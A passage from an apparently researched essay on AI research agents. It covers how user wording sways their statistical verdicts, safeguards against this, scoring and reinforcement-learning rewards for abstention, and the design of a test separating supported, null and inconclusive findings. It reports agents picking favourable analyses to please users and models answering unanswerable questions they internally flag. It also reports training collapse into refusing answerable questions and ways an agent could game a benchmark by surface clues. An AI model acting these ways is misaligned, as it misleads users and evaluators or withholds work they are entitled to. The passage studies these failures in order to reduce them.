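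The effect of the wording also depended on the data. The hospital effects varied by department and grew over time, so an agent could get a small number by pooling everything or a large one by focusing on the later months in maternity. Asher and colleagues saw results shift most in their most flexible designs. Balani and Panda's experiment offered no choice of analyses, so the wording could only change the description. It did so mostly where the summary left some doubt or the request forbade a favourable reading.

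The studies used different models and ran them in different software. No study has given the same agents the same data with all of these requests and recorded every estimate, which one was reported, and the verdict. Until one does, it's safer to assume that any hint about the desired answer may affect the result.

### Safeguards

The most direct protection is a decision rule that the agent can't reinterpret. Someone should write it before the agent learns what the user hopes for, because an agent that knows the desired answer can write a lenient rule. The rule also has to name the analysis that supplies the interval. Otherwise an agent with three tutoring estimates of 9, 5 and 1 could follow the rule and still choose the verdict by choosing the analysis. A program should then apply the rule. For the interval from −3 to 13, it would return "inconclusive", whatever the official had written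 about the board.

None of these studies tested a rule enforced this way. Claude Code's runs show only that an agent may fail to follow a rule it writes and applies itself.

Alternatively, a separate model could write the verdict without seeing the user's request. It would receive a neutral question, the decision rule and the complete log of estimates. The log should come straight from the software, because an agent that has been looking for support might pass on only the favourable results. Balani and Panda's neutral request partly tests this idea. The model interpreted finished statistics without knowing what anyone wanted, and it was wrong in 1 of 120 responses. The full arrangement, in which one agent analyses the data under pressure and another writes the verdict, remains untested. Even a complete log would be lopsided if the first agent had spent most of its time on analyses likely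 to please the user.

Removing the desired conclusion from the request at the start is easier. "Show the board that tutoring works" can become "Does tutoring raise scores by at least 5 points?" before any agent sees it. Allen and Peterson's comparison and UK AISI's results both suggest this would help, although UK AISI tested conversation, not data analysis.

There is less evidence that adding an instruction to be honest helps. In Balani and Panda's test, the request for honesty produced 4 wrong answers out of 30 on the sample that was too small, compared with 1 out of 30 for the neutral request. That difference could easily be chance. The neutral request also left almost no room for improvement, and Balani and Panda didn't test whether an appeal to honesty helps when the same prompt also pushes for a particular result.

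Users should publish their prompts along with the results, including the prompts they tried and abandoned. Readers can then see what the agent was asked for and repeat the analysis with a neutral question, although this doesn't make the agent more reliable. The abandoned prompts matter because a person who tries ten wordings and reports the most pleasing answer has selected a result, just as an agent does when it tries ten methods and reports one. None of these studies tested whether readers make good use of such a record, but there is some reason for optimism because Luo and colleagues' reviewing model caught more flaws when it had the logs and code.

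A user can also check whether wording affects the verdict by running the same analysis three times, asking once for support, once for criticism and once neutrally. The studies used such comparisons to measure the effect of wording, but not to correct a verdict. If the answers differ, the agent is unreliable, but the evidence may be conclusive. An interval of 6 to 12 from a sound trial still supports the tutoring programme, even if an agent told to be brutal finds reasons to doubt it.

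## Scoring and training models to report inconclusive findings

Even when a request is neutral, training can push an agent toward a definite verdict, because developers train and compare models on questions with known answers. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model that is only 10% sure of an answer will average 0.1 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. To maximize its score, it should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

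Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on those 40, gets 10 right by luck and 30 wrong, and scores 70, so a leaderboard would rank it higher.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors. The benchmark sets a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If p is the chance of being right, answering earns on average

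p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 3, the guesser in the example scores 70 − 90 = −20, and the other model keeps its 60 points.

This is Chow's rule with points instead of costs. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions for each question should state the threshold. Otherwise, whether guessing or abstaining scores better depends on a penalty the model hasn't been told, and no model can do best under both low and high penalties. They also want established benchmarks to adopt the penalty, because a few separate tests of false answers have little effect while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

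The scheme doesn't quite fit research because it scores "I don't know" as 0 even when the data can't answer the question. In that case, "inconclusive" is the right answer and should earn the full point. A benchmark needs questions that its designers know to be unanswerable in order to award that point.

### Tests with unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that together contain over 35,000 questions that are unanswerable as written. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or have no known answer.

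AbstentionBench tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long superseded. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it. Longer reasoning generally made them more accurate on reasoning tasks but even less likely to abstain. Training that rewards only correct final answers would be expected to make models abstain less.

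Results for newer models are patchier. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with three models from late 2025. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* and *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* list how often each model abstained when it should have.

| Model | Unanswerable maths problems | Questions whose answers have changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.9% | 35.7% |
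| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.3% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 62.3% | 19.6% |

The percentages are consistent with samples of only 53 maths problems and 56 questions with changed answers. The maths gap is therefore only three problems and could be due to chance, but the other gaps are too large for that. They may still be misleading, because Kirichenko and colleagues counted a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed since the models' training data ended. Newer models have more recent training data, so unless Pan and colleagues updated the labels, some of Gemini 3's "failures" may be correct answers.

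Artificial Analysis tests current models' factual memory with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 0.5 for answering. When the first version launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above 0. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on v1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

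The model's high score comes more from knowledge than from caution. It gets 79% of the questions right, so it must get about 12% wrong and leave about 9% unanswered or partly answered. When it doesn't produce the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

A model's "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all its responses that aren't correct, is hard to interpret without the share of questions it answered. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, comes third with 8%. Another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, came first with 1% in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis. Models that small presumably know very little and get low rates by declining nearly everything.

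### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

A model may fail to abstain because it doesn't notice that a question is unanswerable, or because it notices but answers anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) found signs of the second cause in five small open reasoning models. The models were given maths problems with missing or contradictory information and told to write "I don't know" if a problem had no solution. They wrote this for 17% to 54% of the problems. In most of the other cases, they invented the missing information or repeated their reasoning until they reached the length limit.

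Liu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an answer. More than half of the runs that had kept repeating the same reasoning gave a correct "I don't know" at some point. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often explained it correctly, but that question reveals that the problem is unanswerable. The models' internal activations provide better evidence. A simple classifier using them could tell answerable from unanswerable problems, in most cases with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

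Liu and colleagues then added a monitor that detected this signal and prompted the model to reconsider. Abstention on the unanswerable problems rose to between 61% and 78%, and accuracy on answerable problems changed by less than 3 percentage points.

In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with 53 puzzles from a linguistics competition, in which the solver works out an unfamiliar language from translated examples. In 46 of them, at least one example contained a word that appeared nowhere else and was needed to answer a question. They deleted the most important example from each puzzle and told the models to write "N/A" if a question had become unanswerable.

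Among the damaged puzzles whose full version each model had answered, GPT-5.4 abstained on none, Gemini on two and Claude on 11. Claude also abstained on 10 when a random example was deleted, though, so it wasn't responding to the damage. Yet when asked whether the 46 damaged puzzles were still solvable, GPT-5.4 called 23 unsolvable, Claude 28 and Gemini 33.

Models that spotted the damage as judges may not have noticed it while solving the puzzles. As judges, they saw the original puzzle and its answer key, which makes a missing word much easier to spot. Abstentions were also counted by puzzle, but a deletion usually damages only some of a puzzle's questions. If a model correctly wrote "N/A" for only those questions, its abstentions might not be counted.

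### Rewarding abstention in training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, a program scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A popular reward for teaching abstention, from a method called TruthRL, is +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering scores 2p − 1 on average, which is better than abstaining when p is above 0.5.

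*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared this fixed reward with ordinary scoring and its own method, using questions people typed into Google.

| Model | Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None, only a prompt | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
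| Llama 3.1 8B | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None, only a prompt | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1, 0, −1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

Ordinary scoring eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues' argument implies. With the fixed reward, Qwen abstained too often and gave only about half as many right answers as before training. In another run, Llama ended up abstaining on every question. Gao and colleagues trace this to the early stages of training, when many batches of responses to the same question contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining earns the higher reward. Once all the responses are abstentions, they earn the same reward and the model has nothing left to learn from.

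KARL changes the reward for abstaining from question to question. Abstaining earns +1 if no response in the batch is right, but is penalized as much as a wrong answer if any response is right. Training starts with ordinary scoring on half of the questions, so the model learns to answer before it learns to abstain.

Whether the fixed reward makes models too cautious, as Gao and colleagues say, depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Per 100 questions, KARL's version of Qwen gives 14.4 more right answers than the fixed-reward version and 19.1 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point, KARL's version scores higher only when a wrong answer loses less than 0.75 points. For Llama, the threshold is 1.5 points. With a penalty of 3 points, the fixed-reward version scores higher for both models.

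KARL would also be a poor way to train a research agent to give verdicts. An agent that guesses at random between "supported" and "refuted" will be right at least once in eight tries 99.6% of the time. KARL would therefore penalize "inconclusive" on nearly every question that the data can't settle.

### How a penalty can silence a model

A heavier penalty for errors, meant to make a model more careful, can instead teach it to refuse questions it would usually get right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 20% of the time on the rest, and that a correct answer scores 1, an error −3 and a refusal 0. Its answers average 0.6 on the easier questions and −2.2 on the harder ones. Its overall average is −0.8 if it answers everything and 0.3 if it answers only the easier half. Refusing everything scores 0, which is also a large improvement on −0.8, and training can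 reach that score just by lowering the model's general tendency to answer.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* why the model may then get stuck. If P is its probability of answering, the reward's influence on P is proportional to P(1 − P). That factor is 0.25 at P = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at P = 0.001, because a model that almost never answers is almost never rewarded for a correct answer. Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting far from its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that the usual form of this penalty contains the same factor, so its pull back towards that behaviour fades too. Meanwhile the average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress on the training curve.

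Che and colleagues demonstrated this collapse in answering with a small Qwen2.5 model on 500 factual questions it could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01. When forced to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the harder questions in the training mix, and the model kept answering. A larger version stopped answering just as fast and took more than 6,000 steps to recover. The collapse happens only if answering everything in the training mix loses points, and the researchers built their mix that way.

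Common training methods can also remove the effect of the penalty's size. GRPO, for example, takes a batch of responses to the same question, subtracts the batch's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one is wrong. The wrong response's rescaled reward is −2.65 whether the penalty for an error is 3 or 9. Che and colleagues show that once answers become this rare, training pushes the model to answer whenever it is right more than half the time, whatever threshold the designer wanted.

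Several newer methods adjust the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of the question, but this needn't change the threshold for answering. Pan and colleagues estimate p, the model's probability of answering correctly, from its own attempts and set the reward for abstaining at 1 − 2p. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, which is more than 1 − 2p exactly when p is above 0.5. This is the same as TruthRL's fixed threshold, though they present their method as an advance on it. Their method beat the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 test sets. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, starts from a reward of 1 − p for refusing and an expected reward of p for answering. That also gives a threshold of 0.5, although a further correction applies when the agent refuses too often or too rarely.

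Moderate rewards for abstaining seem safer than large ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they can considerably reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### Training confidence instead

An alternative is to make the model answer every question and state how confident it is, and to leave the decision about abstaining until later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use this reward, where q is the stated confidence:

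- right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
- wrong answer: −q²

A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average if it claims to be certain and 0.36 if it states 0.6, which is the highest average it can get. In general, a model that honestly states its chance p of being right scores p² on average, so the scoring also rewards finding the answer most likely to be right.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs in two thirds of the cases. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training, and the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six unfamiliar datasets, the gap was 0.21 instead of 0.46. That is a clear improvement, but a gap of 0.21 is still large. For example, claims made with 80% confidence could be right only about 60% of the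 time.

Che and colleagues recommend the same approach with more weight on being right. Since p² is nearly flat close to zero, a model that is almost always wrong gains next to nothing from a slight improvement. They doubled the reward for a right answer and applied the threshold only after training. Their small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. They measured confidence with a small classifier attached to the model, so the method may not work as well for confidence stated in words.

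For a research agent, the practical advantage is that a developer can change the threshold to suit each reader's costs without retraining.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published standards for how their models should handle uncertainty. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, since revised, ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The penalties in the section on thresholds (0, 0.5, 1, 3 and 10) follow the same order. The ranking doesn't provide a threshold because it has no numbers. It also ranks "no answer" third even when the evidence is insufficient and saying so would be correct.

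In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. The good professional habits it lists include being honest about what one did and didn't do, how confident one is in one's conclusions, and any mistakes one made. Claude may also report that it can't see a way to do a task as specified, which Anthropic prefers to Claude bypassing a safeguard.

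An agent that followed these standards would avoid most of the faults described in the last two sections. Agents often don't follow them, so a developer has to measure what an agent does with real data.

### A test with three kinds of task

A fair test needs a case where the data can show an effect, one where they can show there is none, and one where they can't settle the question. A designer can create all three by simulating pupils in the tutoring trial and using the district's threshold of 5 points.

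| Task | Simulated trial | Typical 95% interval | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | True gain of 10, with 1,000 pupils per group | 8 to 12 | Supported |
| Absence | True gain of 0, with 1,000 pupils per group | −2 to 2 | Null finding |
| Unsettled | True gain of 0 or 10, with 50 pupils per group | −3 to 13 | Inconclusive |

A small sample doesn't guarantee that a task is unsettled. With 50 pupils per group and a true gain of 10, only 29% of trials are inconclusive under the district's rule. The designer should therefore apply the rule to every simulated dataset and keep only those that give the intended verdict. Half of the unsettled tasks should have a true gain of 0 and half a true gain of 10, so that an agent can't do well by always guessing the same way.

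Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks of each kind, with these invented results.

| Agent | Task | "Supported" | "Null finding" | "Inconclusive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | Effect | **92** | 3 | 5 |
| Bold | Absence | 6 | **88** | 6 |
| Bold | Unsettled | 36 | 24 | **40** |
| Cautious | Effect | **64** | 1 | 35 |
| Cautious | Absence | 1 | **61** | 38 |
| Cautious | Unsettled | 3 | 2 | **95** |

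Each agent gives 220 correct verdicts, so both have an accuracy of 73%. The other measures show how different they are.

| Measure | Calculation | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming rate | Definite verdicts on unsettled tasks / unsettled tasks | 60/100 = 60% | 5/100 = 5% |
| Unjustified inconclusives | "Inconclusive" on the other tasks / number of those tasks | 11/200 = 5.5% | 73/200 = 36.5% |
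| Coverage | Definite verdicts / all tasks | 249/300 = 83% | 132/300 = 44% |
| Selective risk | Wrong definite verdicts / all definite verdicts | 69/249 = 28% | 7/132 = 5% |

Selective risk counts any definite verdict on an unsettled task as wrong, even if it matches the true gain. Reporting a real effect as absent, or an absent effect as real, is a different kind of mistake and should be listed separately. Bold made this mistake in 9 of 200 tasks and Cautious in 2.

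Which agent is better depends on the loss from each kind of result. The section on thresholds assigned a loss of 10 to false support, 4 to false refutation and 1 to an inconclusive finding. A definite verdict on an unsettled task is false half the time here, so its average loss is half that of the corresponding false verdict. With these values, Bold's average loss is 1.17 per task and Cautious's is 0.67. A program that always answered "inconclusive" would average 1.00, so it would serve the district better than Bold. For the district with free volunteers, the loss from false support is only 2, and Bold does better than Cautious, averaging 0.53 against 0.60.

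Bold and Cautious have equal accuracy only because of the mix of tasks. If only a tenth of the tasks were unsettled, Bold's accuracy would be 85% and Cautious's 66%. If half were unsettled, the figures would be 65% and 79%. The overclaiming rate and the rate of unjustified inconclusives don't depend on how many tasks are unsettled, so these are the rates to publish, preferably with the whole table.

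The table has no column for weak conclusions. The easiest way to include them is to ask the agent for a probability alongside its verdict and score the probability separately, using a rule such as the one from Damani and colleagues.

### Who decides that a task cannot be settled

In a simulation, the designer knows the true gain but may be wrong about what the data can show. Suppose the answer key labels a trial inconclusive because a plain comparison of averages gives −3 to 13. An agent adjusts for last year's scores, which correlate at 0.8 with this year's. This removes much of the variation between pupils and, if the estimate stays at 5, narrows the interval to about 0.3 to 9.7. Under the district's rule, that is a weak conclusion in favour of tutoring, so the agent would lose a point despite its better analysis.

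Deleting information from a task doesn't always make it unsolvable. Majmudar and Filatova identified missing words by a simple text match, and they acknowledge that a good solver could sometimes reconstruct those words from related ones. Gemini's score rose from 0.70 to 0.90 on a damaged Cherokee puzzle that it had judged unsolvable. It may have worked out the missing information or remembered the published puzzle, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

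A vote among experts or models would count a skilled minority as wrong, which is also a problem in forensics. Majmudar and Filatova's three judges disagreed on how many of the damaged puzzles were unsolvable, even though they had the answer key.

The most workable solution is probably to build the tasks by simulation, run several good analyses of each, and keep only the tasks on which the analyses agree. An agent that disputes a label could then submit its analysis to a human reviewer. If the reviewer finds the analysis sound and the interval supports the agent's verdict, the label changes for every agent. A lucky guess wouldn't qualify because it has no analysis behind it. Dropping the tasks on which analyses disagree also removes the borderline cases, so an agent's error rate will probably be higher in real work than in the test.

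### How an agent could game the score

The crudest trick, answering "inconclusive" every time, fails here because the rate of unjustified inconclusives would be 100%.

Surface clues are harder to deal with. If every unsettled task has 100 pupils and every other task has 2,000, an agent can get a perfect score by counting rows. The maths questions in AbstentionBench may have a similar weakness, because Kirichenko and colleagues made many of them unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. A model could learn to abstain whenever a question looks too short.

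The designer can vary the test cases so that sample size alone doesn't reveal whether a result is conclusive. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 5 instead of 20, a trial with 50 pupils per group gives an interval about 4 points wide, which is narrow enough to show a gain of 10 or rule out a gain of 5. A trial with thousands of pupils is still inconclusive if the tutored pupils all came from schools that volunteered. The designer can also generate new random numbers for each round of testing so that an agent can't memorise the answers.

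A model can also gain points through vague wording. One grader might read "encouraging, though questions remain" as a weak conclusion, and another might read it as an inconclusive finding. The test should require one of the three verdicts in a fixed field, so that a program can grade the answer.

An agent can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as by answering "inconclusive" after its script crashed. Asking the agent why the result is inconclusive, and scoring its explanation too, would catch many of these cases. The correct explanation would be "too few pupils" for the small trial and "the schools volunteered" for the large one.

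The instructions also affect the result. Warning an agent that some tasks can't be settled will probably make it more cautious than it is in ordinary use, as Afane and colleagues' detailed instructions did for GPT 5.2. Kalai and colleagues' stated threshold is fair to the models, but a test that uses it measures what they can do when told the rules. Most users won't state a threshold, so the designer should run the test with and without the warning and publish both tables.
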